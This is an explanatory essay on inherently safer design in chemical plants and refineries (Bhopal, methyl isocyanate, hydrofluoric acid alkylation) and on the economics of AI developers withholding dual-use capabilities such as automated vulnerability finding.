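# The cost of giving up AI capability for safety, and whether such restraint can survive competition

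## Inherent safety and the price of a missing capability

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard instead of adding equipment or procedures to contain it. Chemical engineers developed the idea in the 1970s, and in their industry it sometimes saves money, because a plant with fewer hazards needs less safety equipment. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice. They can leave out an ability that could do serious harm, or keep it and try to control who uses it and how. But customers often pay for the dangerous ability, so a company that gives it up loses sales, which a competitor may pick up.

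### Removing a hazard and guarding against it

The approach goes back to Trevor Kletz, who worked at the British chemical company ICI. In his lecture "What you don't have, can't leak", Kletz attacked the practice of keeping large stocks of flammable or toxic material at factories. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), he wanted engineers to eliminate hazards where they could, rather than rely on safety systems and procedures to manage them.

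*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) treats a hazard as a property of a material or the conditions of its use, rather than an event, so removing the hazard means changing one or the other. A lawn mower's hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed. A string trimmer is inherently safer because it cuts grass without such a blade. Other protections keep the blade but try to prevent it from injuring people: a metal deck blocks hands and feet, a switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, and training teaches the operator to wear steel-toed shoes. Engineers class these protections as passive, active and procedural, respectively. All three are add-on safeguards, which are devices or procedures that contain a hazard that is still present. Hendershot considers removing the hazard usually the most reliable option and procedures the least, though most real systems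 need a mixture.

The standard chemical example is methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic and extremely flammable liquid. Some pesticide plants make it as an intermediate, a chemical produced in one step and used up in a later one. In 1984 a cloud of MIC escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. Kletz pointed out in Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009) that storing the MIC had been convenient but not essential. The tank held a hundred tons, but if the plant had used its MIC as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Kletz wrote that within a year of the disaster, many companies had cut or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates.

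The Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, still had a large stock of MIC in 2008, when an explosion there killed two workers and threw debris against the shield around an MIC tank. The shield held, but federal investigators found that the debris could have struck a vent pipe instead and let the gas out. A plant in Texas also generates MIC but consumes it moments later, as the National Research Council notes, so it has no such tank and needs no shield.

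A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and may be worse for another. Bayer's process put the surrounding community at greater risk because of the volume of MIC in storage, but it generated considerably less wastewater. Storing less of a chemical can mean more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the road.

### A hazard in the process, a hazard in the product

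MIC was a good candidate for removal because nobody was buying it. Changing the whole route to a product can likewise remove hazardous chemicals without changing what the customer buys. For many years companies made acrylate esters, which go into paints and plastics, using acetylene, carbon monoxide, nickel carbonyl and hydrogen chloride, a mix of explosive, poisonous and corrosive substances. Most of the industry now makes the same esters by first oxidising propylene. Propylene burns, so the new route has hazards of its own, but Hendershot judges it clearly safer.

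In chemistry, though, a safer process can also change the product. Some ways of making the pesticide aldicarb without MIC could have yielded a less pure product, according to the National Research Council. Sometimes the product itself is hazardous. Solvent-based paint is flammable, so removing that hazard means selling a different paint. Water-based paint removes it, but microbes can grow in it, so the manufacturer adds a biocide. In AI, unlike in chemical engineering, it is close to normal for removing a hazard to change the product.

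*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) applies the idea to machine learning, describing inherently safe design as excluding a hazard instead of controlling it. It suggests that developers can do this by insisting on models that people can interpret, or by leaving out input variables that do not cause the outcome the model predicts. The paper concedes that accuracy may fall as a result, so even this mild version of inherent safety can make a product less capable.

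Inherent safety means giving up much more in today's most capable systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that such systems are safe enough, keeps the engineers' order of preference: eliminate the hazard if possible, otherwise reduce the risk. It warns that elimination may not always be possible because these systems are so complex to develop. It counts guardrails, such as filters that block dangerous requests, as risk reduction. But even a developer who knew how to remove a dangerous ability might not want to, because useful abilities would be lost with it.

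Finding flaws in software shows why. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, steal data or take control. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw first. Only then does their work differ, as the defender writes a fix and the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An ability that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called a dual-use capability.

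In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another that had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers have since fixed all of these flaws, but an attacker who had the same model first could have used them to break in.

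Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Its *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's test results, gives these skills as the main reason and describes them as "inherently dual-use". The company instead offered the model to a limited group of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 of them had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. That figure suggests both how useful the ability can be and what an attacker could do with it.

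Union Carbide's customers wanted pesticide and had no use for the MIC in the tank at Bhopal, but Anthropic's partners want the flaw-finding itself. Once their free credits run out, they pay $25 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. The model also has no separate component for this skill that could be removed the way a tank can be drained. Anthropic attributes the model's skill in cybersecurity to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a developer who tries to remove the dangerous skill risks damaging the general abilities that ordinary programmers pay for.

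### Counting the cost

A forgone capability is something an AI system can do, or could be trained to do, that its developer removes, never builds or does not offer. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was a forgone capability for nearly all of Anthropic's customers, even though the company had built it and was using the model internally.

To work out what that costs, chemical engineers would begin with lifecycle cost, which is everything a plant or system costs from design to closure, including safety equipment, upkeep, insurance and accidents. Under British guidance on major hazards, which Murphy and Ackroyd quote in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, designers should consider the "true full life costs" of their options, because comparing purchase prices alone can put the safer design at a disadvantage. An AI developer can similarly add up the costs of training, filters, monitoring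 staff and misuse. But a developer comparing a safer system with a more capable one also has to count the income it would give up by choosing the safer one, whereas doing without the MIC tank would have meant no lost income.

AI researchers call a related cost the alignment tax. The EA Forum defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. An aligned system is, roughly, one that does what people intend it to do. The tax may take the form of money, delay or weaker performance, and it is negative when safety work raises a system's commercial value by more than it costs. The researcher Paul Christiano says people can respond to a positive tax by finding ways to pay it, for instance by helping groups of developers to coordinate, or by finding techniques that reduce it. Forgone capability overlaps with the alignment tax but is a separate problem,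 because a system that does exactly what its user intends can still be dangerous if the user intends harm.

The cost of restraint also depends on whose losses are counted. The private cost is the loss to the firm that practises restraint, while the social cost is the net loss to everyone, after counting what rivals supply instead. These costs can differ greatly, and the gap depends on leakage, the share of demand for a withheld capability that moves to suppliers who do not withhold it.

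Suppose 100 companies each pay a developer $10,000 a year for a flaw-finding tool. The tool is worth $15,000 a year to each company, and running it costs the developer $2,000 per customer. The developer then withdraws it. Some customers move to a rival that has an identical tool with the same price and running costs, and the others go without.

| Leakage | Private cost to the developer | Rival's gain | Customers' loss | Social cost |
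|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $800,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 60% | $800,000 | $480,000 | $200,000 | $520,000 |
| 100% | $800,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |

The social cost is the developer's loss plus the customers' loss, minus the rival's gain. It falls as leakage rises, but so does the harm that the withdrawal prevents, which the table leaves out. If attackers move to the rival as readily as customers do, the withdrawal stops only 40% of the misuse at 60% leakage and none at 100%, while the developer loses $800,000 in every case.

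The table simplifies real cases. Attackers may switch to a rival faster than honest customers, who have contracts and compliance departments, or more slowly if the rival checks its customers. The loss to society may also be larger than the table shows, because a repaired flaw in OpenBSD protects people who never paid for the tool that found it. A developer's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of society's loss, and can be too high or too low.

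Leakage is hardest to prevent when the alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. After publishing such a model, a developer cannot recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a case from October 2026 in which one such model, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the fixes had reached users.

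### The competitors

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and their flagship models are proprietary. Meta also competes with them. Several Chinese companies release model weights, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Amazon, in the United States, also releases model weights.

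The leading AI companies' best models are close in ability. On Artificial Analysis' composite index, Anthropic's scores 65 (*Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), OpenAI's about 62 and Google's 60 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public proprietary model, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

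An AI developer that holds back with no assurance that others will do the same is practising unilateral restraint. It can reduce its losses, for example through trusted access, which means offering a restricted capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Developers and governments can also try to change the competition itself, for example through pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Whether any of this is worth attempting depends on how much the developer and everyone else lose through restraint, and on what would make restraint last when a rival may be only months away from selling the capability that the developer held back.

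## How removing a hazard can make a chemical plant cheaper

Companies have to pay to buy, test, repair and eventually replace safety equipment. Kletz (1985), in *Cheaper, safer plants, or, Wealth and safety at work*, used these costs as an economic argument for removing hazards, and engineers have repeated it ever since. The reasoning is sound, but few people have measured the saving, and companies have been slow to pursue it.

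### Where the savings come from

Much of the saving comes from holding less material, because smaller vessels generally cost less. Lawrence (1996), in *Quantifying Inherent Safety of Chemical Process Routes*, gives nitroglycerine as an extreme example. Until the 1950s, manufacturers made this explosive in one-tonne batches that spent 120 minutes in the reactor. A continuous reactor with better mixing then cut the time to 2 minutes and the contents to 1 kilogram. Better mixing can also save money by improving the yield, since raw materials are usually a plant's largest running cost (Edwards, 2004, *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?*).

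Safety equipment is the other large item. Industry insiders told Edwards that equipment for safety, health and environmental protection makes up 10–50% of the capital cost of a conventional plant. Staff also have to test and maintain the alarms and the trips, which shut a process down automatically when something goes wrong. According to Lawrence, this testing and maintenance can double the expected cost of the safety equipment.

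One safeguard can also create the need for another. Lawrence repeats Kletz's example of a manhole cover that might leak flammable vapour. Engineers add a four-metre vent to protect passers-by, then a flame arrester in case of fire, a platform for cleaning the arrester, and handrails for the platform. A better seal on the cover might have been enough.

Sometimes the safer design costs more to buy. If the contents of a vessel can overheat, engineers usually choose a vessel built for normal pressure and add a trip to cut off the heat and a relief system to let out vapour. In *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, Ellis compares this with a vessel strong enough for the highest credible pressure. The thicker steel costs more, but nobody has to maintain a trip for decades. Ellis warns that the extra strength may not be worth the money for a large storage tank.

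The remaining savings are smaller or harder to predict. Insurers may charge less. Mansfield and Cassidy, in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, expect emergency plans to become simpler. A plant that worries its neighbours less can be built in more places, so its land may be cheaper. Edwards's insiders thought companies could save 10% on maintenance and 20% on downtime. Accident costs should also be lower on average, because accidents happen less often or release less material.

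The company has to weigh these savings against the cost of finding a safer process, testing it and designing a plant around it. If the plant already exists, it also has to pay for the conversion and loses production during the work.

### The lifecycle cost formula

These items add up to a lifecycle cost, L:

L = K + R + a × (M + N + B + pD) + Z

K is the price of the plant, including its safety equipment, and R is the cost of any extra research, redesign or conversion. The yearly costs are upkeep and testing (M), production lost to downtime (N), and insurance and emergency planning (B). If a serious accident has a yearly probability p and would cost the company D, its expected yearly cost is pD. Z is the cost of closing the plant, in today's money. The factor a converts a constant yearly cost over T years into today's money at a discount rate r, and equals [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r. The yearly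 costs should also include raw materials and labour if these differ between the two designs. The formula leaves out revenue because both plants sell the same product.

The figures below are invented. They assume a 20-year plant life and an 8% discount rate, so *a* is about 9.82. They leave out the costs of raw materials, labour and closure, which are assumed to be the same for both plants.

| Cost, in millions of dollars | Conventional plant | Safer plant |
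|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | 75 | 77 |
| Safety equipment | 25 | 15 |
| Extra research and redesign | 0 | 10 |
| Upkeep and testing, per year | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Downtime, per year | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Insurance and emergency planning, per year | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Expected accident losses, per year | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Lifecycle cost** | **171.7** | **161.4** |

The safer plant costs slightly more to build once the research is included, but $10.3 million less over its life. Lower accident losses account for only about $2.5 million of that saving, because serious accidents are rare and D covers only what the company would pay. Most of the harm from an accident like Bhopal falls on other people, so a company could lose money by choosing a safer plant even when society would gain from it.

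Now suppose the company already owns the conventional plant. It cannot get back the $100 million it spent. If conversion costs $50 million on top of the $10 million for research, the company pays $60 million to save $12.3 million.

### Evidence from models and plants

The best-known attempt to measure the link between safety and cost, published by David Edwards and Duncan Lawrence in 1993, compared six chemical routes for making methyl methacrylate, the raw material of acrylic glass. Lawrence's thesis gives the details. They estimated costs for plants in Western Europe that would make 50,000 tonnes a year, in German marks at mid-1988 prices. For each reaction step, they scored the most hazardous chemical on its quantity, toxicity, flammability and explosiveness, then added points for extreme temperatures, high pressures and poor yields. A route's hazard score is the sum of its steps' scores.

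| Route | Steps | Hazard score | Production cost per tonne | Cost including a 20% return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetone cyanohydrin (the conventional route) | 6 | 103 | 1,433 | 2,412 |
| Ethylene via propionaldehyde | 4 | 79 | 1,332 | 2,038 |
| Propylene | 4 | 67 | 1,026 | 1,765 |
| Ethylene via methyl propionate | 3 | 52 | 1,074 | 1,525 |
| Isobutylene | 3 | 49 | 1,078 | 1,753 |
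| Tertiary butyl alcohol | 3 | 47 | 927 | 1,640 |

The more hazardous routes tend to cost more. Differences in hazard score account statistically for 82% of the variation in production cost, and for 90% once the cost includes a return on investment. For capital cost alone the figure is only 52–59%. A panel of eight experts ranked the routes' safety in much the same order as the hazard scores.

Six routes to one product is a small sample, though, and the conventional route, which uses hydrogen cyanide, is far more hazardous and expensive than the rest. Without it, the 90% falls to about 69%, just below the 70% that Lawrence considers a good correlation. The number of steps is also almost perfectly correlated with the hazard score. A longer route needs more equipment whether or not its chemicals are dangerous, so the comparison cannot show how much of the saving comes from removing hazards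 and how much from removing steps. It also cannot test whether safer plants need less maintenance, because the cost data set maintenance at 4% of the price of the main plant.

Eastman Chemical's process for methyl acetate, a solvent, raises the same difficulty. It uses reactive distillation, in which a single column carries out both the reaction and the separation. A conventional plant divides these between a reactor and several distillation columns. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023), an article in the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists reactive distillation among the techniques that allow smaller equipment and may raise profits. But a company would want to replace a row of columns with one even if methyl acetate were harmless. Mansfield and Cassidy suspected that the existing examples of inherently safe processes had probably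 come about through other pressures, such as economics. If so, the famous examples are cheap partly because engineers chose them for being cheap, and we can learn little from them about what it would cost to remove the next hazard.

Data from working plants would be better evidence, but Edwards found no published case in which a company gave figures for the money or time a safer design had saved. He attributed this to commercial confidentiality. His own figures came from a survey and from insiders, who also claimed that such projects typically pay for themselves in less than two years. One specialist firm, which was selling the equipment, told him that its whole continuous plant cost less than half as much as the stirred tank in a conventional plant and made three times as much product.

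The European Commission helped fund INSIDE, a project begun in 1994 to get more companies to use inherently safer design. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 companies and reviewed over 100 publications. Mansfield, Turney and colleagues report in *How to Integrate Inherent SHE in Process Development and Plant Design* that many of the publications repeated the same points and examples, often adding little to Kletz's early work, so the evidence may come from only a few plants. Several of the companies thought the approach could reduce lifecycle costs, while several doubted that it was cost-effective and wanted to see good case studies first. The project was not neutral, since its record in CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists lower lifetime costs as a benefit of the approach and says the project aimed to develop tools that can "persuade" industry to adopt it.

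Later work has mostly been about how to justify a safer design. In 2003 J.P. Gupta, Dennis Hendershot and Sam Mannan argued that inherent safety is cheaper when the costs of process safety are counted over a plant's life. *A Simplified Method for the Economical Evaluation of Safety-Related Modifications* (2024) groups their paper with work by Abrahamsen and colleagues (2020) and Tikadar and colleagues (2021), and says this literature mainly concerns new facilities. It notes that an old plant that is already running is a harder case.

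### Savings in existing plants

The most useful evidence on existing plants comes from a field trial with companies in the Netherlands and Greece in 1997 and 1998, reported in Zwetsloot and Ashford's *The Feasibility of Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in Industrial Firms* (2002). Three of the four cases were existing facilities: an acid plant at the Hoogovens steelworks, a storage and distribution unit at the chemical company DSM, and the factory of ELAIS, a Greek maker of edible oils. The fourth was a refinery that ELAIS was planning. The four cases produced 36 options for improvement. The researchers judged 26 of them economically feasible, most with a payback time of less than two years, and the companies carried out nine during the project.

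The 36 options included ordinary safeguards and training, so the result is less encouraging for existing plants than it sounds. At Hoogovens, four of the ten options were complete a year later: a filter, some cameras, operator training and updated work instructions. Zwetsloot and Ashford class the filter and cameras as add-ons, and the training and instructions as improvements in staff capabilities. Hoogovens had immediately rejected the one option that would have replaced the process itself, because it required a huge investment. The payback times were also forecasts, and at Hoogovens they came from a rough cost-benefit analysis.

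Safety at the acid plant did improve sharply. Environmental incidents fell from 13 in the first half of 1997 to one in the second. But most of the improvement came before anyone had carried out the options, and the staff credited the workshops, which had helped them understand the process.

ELAIS had not yet built its new refinery, so changes should have been easiest to make there. The researchers proposed nine, including a distillation method that needed no flammable solvent. ELAIS used none of them, citing financial reasons, although the researchers had calculated that the changes were financially favourable. They suspected that the company was simply hesitant. The people responsible for the new plant had opposed the project from the beginning and withheld information from the researchers.

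Small changes can still save money in an old plant. In an AIChE article, four safety consultants suggest replacing painted carbon steel pipes with stainless steel, which costs more to install but may cost less over its life because it needs less maintenance. They also suggest moving electrical switchgear away from areas where flammable vapour may collect, which removes a source of ignition and lets the company buy a standard enclosure instead of a special one. The article gives examples like these but no audited savings.

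A company may also save money by moving a hazard to someone else's site. Water treatment works can replace chlorine gas with bleach, but the bleach factory may then need more chlorine. After an explosion killed 28 people at Flixborough in England in 1974, the owners rebuilt the plant to start from phenol, which removed the step that had caused the disaster. Lawrence points out that making phenol involves a different oxidation that is just as hazardous, so the danger had moved to the supplier. A lifecycle account that covered only the rebuilt plant would count this as an improvement.

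Contra Costa County in California went further than most places and required its hazardous sites to use inherently safer systems unless they could show that the cost would make this impractical. Edwards relays early reports that sites had cut their stocks of hazardous chemicals. For water treatment, according to these reports, some had begun making chlorine on site, and others had switched to ozone or ultraviolet light. The reports gave no costs, so it is unclear whether switching saved the sites money.

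### Why companies were slow to adopt it

Companies have reason to build safer plants if these are often cheaper, but the INSIDE interviews suggested that many had never considered it. Only about a fifth of the companies had much awareness of the idea in their development or design departments. Lack of awareness made up 30% of the hurdles interviewees named, conservatism 20%, legal requirements 15%, and cost and time pressure 15%.

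A survey that Gupta and Edwards published in 2002 had different results. All 63 respondents, from 11 countries, knew about inherently safer design, and 70% said they had used it. But the respondents were safety practitioners, mostly in industry and universities, rather than the chemists who choose a process. They gave 39 reasons for not using it. Seven were that plants were already safe enough or that no regulation required it, and seven were that suitable methods were lacking. Edwards labels the other 25, or 64%, "conservatism", a category that combines a preference for traditional methods with doubts about the benefits, including the cost. Few companies had published any figures, so doubting the savings was not obviously conservative.

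Edwards's best explanation for the doubts is that ordinary cost estimates hide the saving. Early in a project, estimators price the main equipment and multiply by factors taken from existing plants, which have the usual amount of safety equipment. In the invented example above, the conventional plant needs one dollar of safety equipment for every three dollars of main equipment. An estimator who applied that ratio to the safer plant would price it at $102.7 million before research, instead of $92 million. Suppose he also set upkeep at 4% of this price and insurance and emergency planning at 1%, assumed the usual downtime and ignored accidents. The safer plant would then look about $14 million more expensive over its life than the conventional one, although it is $10.3 million cheaper.

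A better estimate may come too late to change the design. According to a figure cited by Mansfield and Cassidy, a company may have committed up to 80% of a plant's cost by the time it has drawn up the conceptual flowsheet, the first outline of the process. Safety specialists often arrive later. Stanley Grossel, who had designed chemical processes since 1950, described the result in a 2003 letter to a trade magazine. When he told managers that a process was hazardous and that they should modify it, they would reply that they had already spent too much time and money, and that he should add as much safety equipment as necessary.

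Mansfield and Cassidy contrast this with the success of HAZOP, a study in which a team works through a detailed design looking for what might go wrong. Managers can schedule and budget for a HAZOP, whereas inherent safety was only a concept that nobody was responsible for.

The risk of new technology also falls on people who gain little from it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz discusses Higee, a rotating distillation device that his former employer ICI invented. It can halve the cost of distillation equipment, and Edwards adds that it can cut the amount of material inside by a factor of 1,000. Yet very few companies bought it. Distillation equipment is a small part of a project's cost, so a manager who chose Higee would save a small percentage and risk delaying the entire plant. Kletz thought the large companies should each install one or two units and cover any losses centrally, but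 many had reorganised into separate businesses and no longer had a central department that could pay. One respondent to the 2002 survey said that management would take the credit for a success, but after a failure "my neck will be on the block".

Regulators did little to change these incentives, and some older rules made them worse. Mansfield and colleagues cite rules that required a relief valve even on a vessel strong enough to withstand the highest pressure it could face, so a company that bought the stronger vessel had to pay for the valve as well. According to AIChE, the US Environmental Protection Agency declined in 1996 to make companies search for safer technologies, on the grounds that their safety teams regularly suggested such changes anyway.

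Competition made companies focus on the short term. Edwards found that they wanted capital spending to pay for itself within a year or less, so they could reject even a project that paid back in 18 months. Makers of speciality chemicals cared more about reaching the market before their rivals than about production costs. Drug companies also had a regulatory reason to keep the first process that worked, because regulators approve the process along with the drug.

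Edwards also describes a contract manufacturer that had to replace its chlorine supply after a fire and a major chlorine release. Equipment to make the gas on site as needed would have been inherently safer, but installing it would have taken longer than rebuilding the old system, with its large tank of liquid chlorine. The company rebuilt the old system because a shorter shutdown gave it the best chance of keeping its customers.

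## Why many refineries kept hydrofluoric acid

More than 40 American oil refineries still use hydrofluoric acid (HF), which can form a toxic cloud when it escapes. Sulfuric acid does the same job, mostly stays liquid when it spills, and has been available for about as long as refineries have used HF. Drivers would not notice the change in their gasoline. Refineries have kept HF largely because they already own HF units that work, and replacing one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

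### What the acid does

A refinery breaks heavy oil into lighter products in a unit called a catalytic cracker. Some of the resulting molecules, such as butenes and isobutane, are too light to make good gasoline. Alkylation uses an acid catalyst to join them into larger molecules called alkylate, which is valuable in gasoline because it has a high octane rating and very little sulfur. According to Becht's *Critical Considerations and Factors for US Refiners to Address* (2022), which the refiners' trade group AFPM published, alkylation is also the only economic use for a refinery's isobutane. A refinery that shut its alkylation unit would therefore probably have to shut the cracker too.

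HF can penetrate the skin and fill the lungs with fluid, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it as lethal at 30 parts per million. It boils at about 20°C, so a leak can quickly form a low cloud that drifts off the site. Some refineries use modified HF, which contains an additive meant to keep more of the acid out of the air.

Sulfuric acid causes severe burns, but it barely evaporates at ordinary temperatures, so a spill mainly threatens people close to it. Its main drawback is that a sulfuric acid unit uses about 200 times as much acid as an HF unit. It also needs tanks for both fresh and spent acid. The refinery must either build a plant to regenerate the spent acid or send it away, which Becht estimates would take about 500 truckloads a month. The trucks would be a hazard too, because spent acid contains sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas. Both kinds of unit are also full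 of flammable hydrocarbons.

Two newer technologies avoid both hydrofluoric and sulfuric acid. Ionic liquids are salts that are liquid at low temperatures and hardly evaporate, while solid catalysts need no liquid acid. Neither is widely used. In 2022 Becht counted about 100 sulfuric acid units worldwide, fewer than ten that used ionic liquids, and two that used solid catalysts, both in China. Becht considered only sulfuric acid proven enough to recommend. The one American refinery with an ionic liquid unit belongs to Chevron, which helped develop the process.

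### The price of switching

When EPA proposed in 2022 that refineries study alternatives to HF, it put the cost of converting a unit at $35 million to $900 million. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2023) raised the lower figure to $50 million. EPA collected these costs from refiners, technology companies and AFPM, and several are for new units at refineries that were expanding.

| Source of the figure | Year | Technology | Barrels of alkylate per day | Cost | Cost per daily barrel |
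|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exelus, a technology company | 2011 | Solid catalyst | Not given | $50 million | Unknown |
| Chevron, Salt Lake City | 2016 | Ionic liquid, conversion | 4,500 | $87 million | $19,300 |
| Delek, Louisiana | 2018 | Sulfuric acid, new unit | 6,000 | $103 million | $17,200 |
| Valero, Houston | 2016 | Sulfuric acid, new unit | 13,000 | $300 million | $23,100 |
| Valero, Louisiana | 2017 | Sulfuric acid, new unit | 25,000 | $400 million | $16,000 |
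| DuPont, which licenses the technology | 2016 | Sulfuric acid | 25,000 | $155 million | $6,200 |
| Estimate for Torrance, California | 2017 | Sulfuric acid, conversion | 30,000 | $900 million | $30,000 |

Much of the range reflects the size of the unit. The four projects that refiners announced cost between $16,000 and $23,100 per daily barrel. DuPont's estimate is about a third of that, but it was based on 2010 labour rates, and DuPont wanted to sell the technology. The Torrance figure includes $300 million for a plant to regenerate the acid. Without that plant, the cost is $20,000 per daily barrel, in line with the announced projects.

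Industry estimates have risen. In 2015 AFPM said that modifying or replacing an HF unit would cost $100 million to $500 million. By 2024 it put the cost at up to $800 million. Becht estimates $200 million to $850 million for a new sulfuric acid unit, or $362 million to $1,013 million including a safety assessment, demolition of the old unit and an acid regeneration plant.

Becht estimates that converting all 41 refineries that had HF units in 2022 would cost $15 billion to $41 billion. It says this covers only the new units, but the total seems to include the extras too. Multiplying its estimate for one refinery by 41 gives $8 billion to $35 billion for the units alone and $15 billion to $42 billion with the extras. Both ends of the published range are unrealistic because they assume that every refinery would cost as much to convert as the cheapest or the most expensive one.

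The announced projects allow a rough check of Becht's range. American HF units can make about 500,000 barrels of alkylate a day. At $16,000 to $23,100 per daily barrel, replacing all the units would cost $8 billion to $11.5 billion, before demolition and acid regeneration. At the Torrance rate, which includes regeneration, it would cost $15 billion. Construction prices have risen since those projects, but the lower end of Becht's range is still much more plausible than the upper end.

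### Why the old unit wins

Becht estimates that a sulfuric acid unit costs only 5–10% more to build than an HF unit. If the sulfuric acid unit costs $300 million, a company with no existing unit would pay $14 million to $27 million more for it than for an HF unit. A company with a working HF unit would have to spend the full $300 million, plus about $30 million to demolish the old unit. What it paid for the HF unit is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover whichever option it chooses. The company is right to ignore that cost, so keeping the old unit is far cheaper.

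Refiners' choices fit this explanation. Delek and Valero picked sulfuric acid for all three new units in the table. Across the country, sulfuric acid accounts for 52% of alkylation capacity and HF for 47%, so plenty of refineries can make money without HF.

Conversion may also interrupt production. If the only space for the new unit is where the old one stands, the refinery could go about three years without alkylation. Conversion can also cost more than the refinery is worth. PBF Energy bought the whole Torrance refinery in 2016 for $538 million, while the estimate for converting its alkylation unit was $900 million. Becht calculates that a new unit would cost 30–110% of the value of the refinery it served, and predicts that four to nine refineries would close if the government banned HF. AFPM had an obvious interest in that prediction, but some closures are plausible given how high conversion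 costs are relative to refinery prices.

A refinery that switched to sulfuric acid would have little chance of recovering the cost from customers, because it would be selling the same alkylate as before. Competitors that already use sulfuric acid would not have to pay for a conversion.

The owner's accounts also leave out most of the danger to neighbours. Suppose a refinery is worth $600 million and converting it costs $330 million. In a catastrophic HF release, the owner would lose the entire refinery and 1,000 people nearby would die, with each life valued at $10 million. The new unit has no comparable risk and costs the same to run. With the 20-year life and 8% discount rate used for the invented chemical plant earlier, the owner saves money by converting only if the chance of a release is greater than about 1 in 18 per year, but conversion is worthwhile for society as a whole once the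 chance exceeds about 1 in 315.

If the real risk lies between those two figures, the owner will keep the HF unit even though conversion would do more good than harm. The threat of lawsuits would do little to change this, because a company whose only asset is the refinery has already lost everything in this example and could pay the victims only from any insurance it had.

### Torrance and Philadelphia

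An accident at Torrance in February 2015 nearly tested these numbers. The refinery, which ExxonMobil then owned, is in a densely populated part of greater Los Angeles. Hydrocarbons built up in a pollution control device and exploded, injuring two workers and scattering dust up to a mile away. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that a piece of debris had hit scaffolding in the alkylation unit and narrowly missed a tank that held tens of thousands of pounds of modified HF (Reilly, 2024, *Potentially lethal chemical takes center stage in EPA reg fight*).

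More than 300,000 people live within three miles of the refinery. The CSB concluded that if the tank had ruptured, many of them could have died or been seriously injured. As at Bayer's pesticide plant in 2008, an explosion in one part of the site could have released a toxic chemical stored in another. The near miss with the tank added nothing to the money ExxonMobil lost from the explosion.

On June 21, 2019, HF escaped from a refinery in Philadelphia. A corroded pipe elbow in the alkylation unit broke and released propane mixed with HF, and the cloud caught fire. Explosions then threw a vessel fragment weighing about 38,000 pounds across the Schuylkill River. The CSB's 2022 final report traced the break to the elbow's steel, which contained more nickel and copper than the neighbouring pipes and so corroded faster in HF. The elbow was more than 40 years old, and the refinery had never checked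 its thickness.

About 5,200 pounds of HF escaped, and the CSB estimated that some 3,300 pounds of it got into the air. Nobody died. An operator had quickly drained most of the unit's acid into an emergency drum, an add-on safeguard that probably prevented something much worse. The property damage was $342 million, according to insurance figures that EPA cites, and the refinery closed.

The CSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. After Philadelphia, it urged EPA to require every refinery with an HF unit to analyse safer alternatives and assess whether they were practicable. It also asked EPA to start reviewing HF under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main federal law on dangerous chemicals.

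### The argument over safety

AFPM says that refineries have used HF safely since the Second World War, with few releases and no deaths off site. They follow RP 751, an American Petroleum Institute standard for running HF units that was last revised in 2021. Becht reports that the number of releases has typically fallen after each new edition. Becht also argues that switching to sulfuric acid would create new risks at the refinery and along the supply chain without making the public safer.

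This last claim is hard to accept, because a truck crash that spills sulfuric acid, though serious, does not threaten 300,000 people at once. The United Steelworkers, a union that represents refinery workers, argued against HF in a 2013 report, saying that a large release in a crowded area would be so destructive that "it may be impossible for any refiner or community to be fully prepared". Steve Goldsmith, who leads a residents' group formed in Torrance after the 2015 explosion, told Reilly that "the science clearly says this stuff has got to go."

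The safety record deserves more weight than the critics give it. Forty refineries operating for 80 years would add up to 3,200 refinery-years. If each refinery had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a release that killed people off the site, the probability of no such release in that period would be about 4%. This estimate is rough because the number of HF units has changed over time, and old equipment like the Philadelphia elbow may be more dangerous than the record suggests. Still, the yearly risk at a typical refinery is probably below 1 in 1,000.

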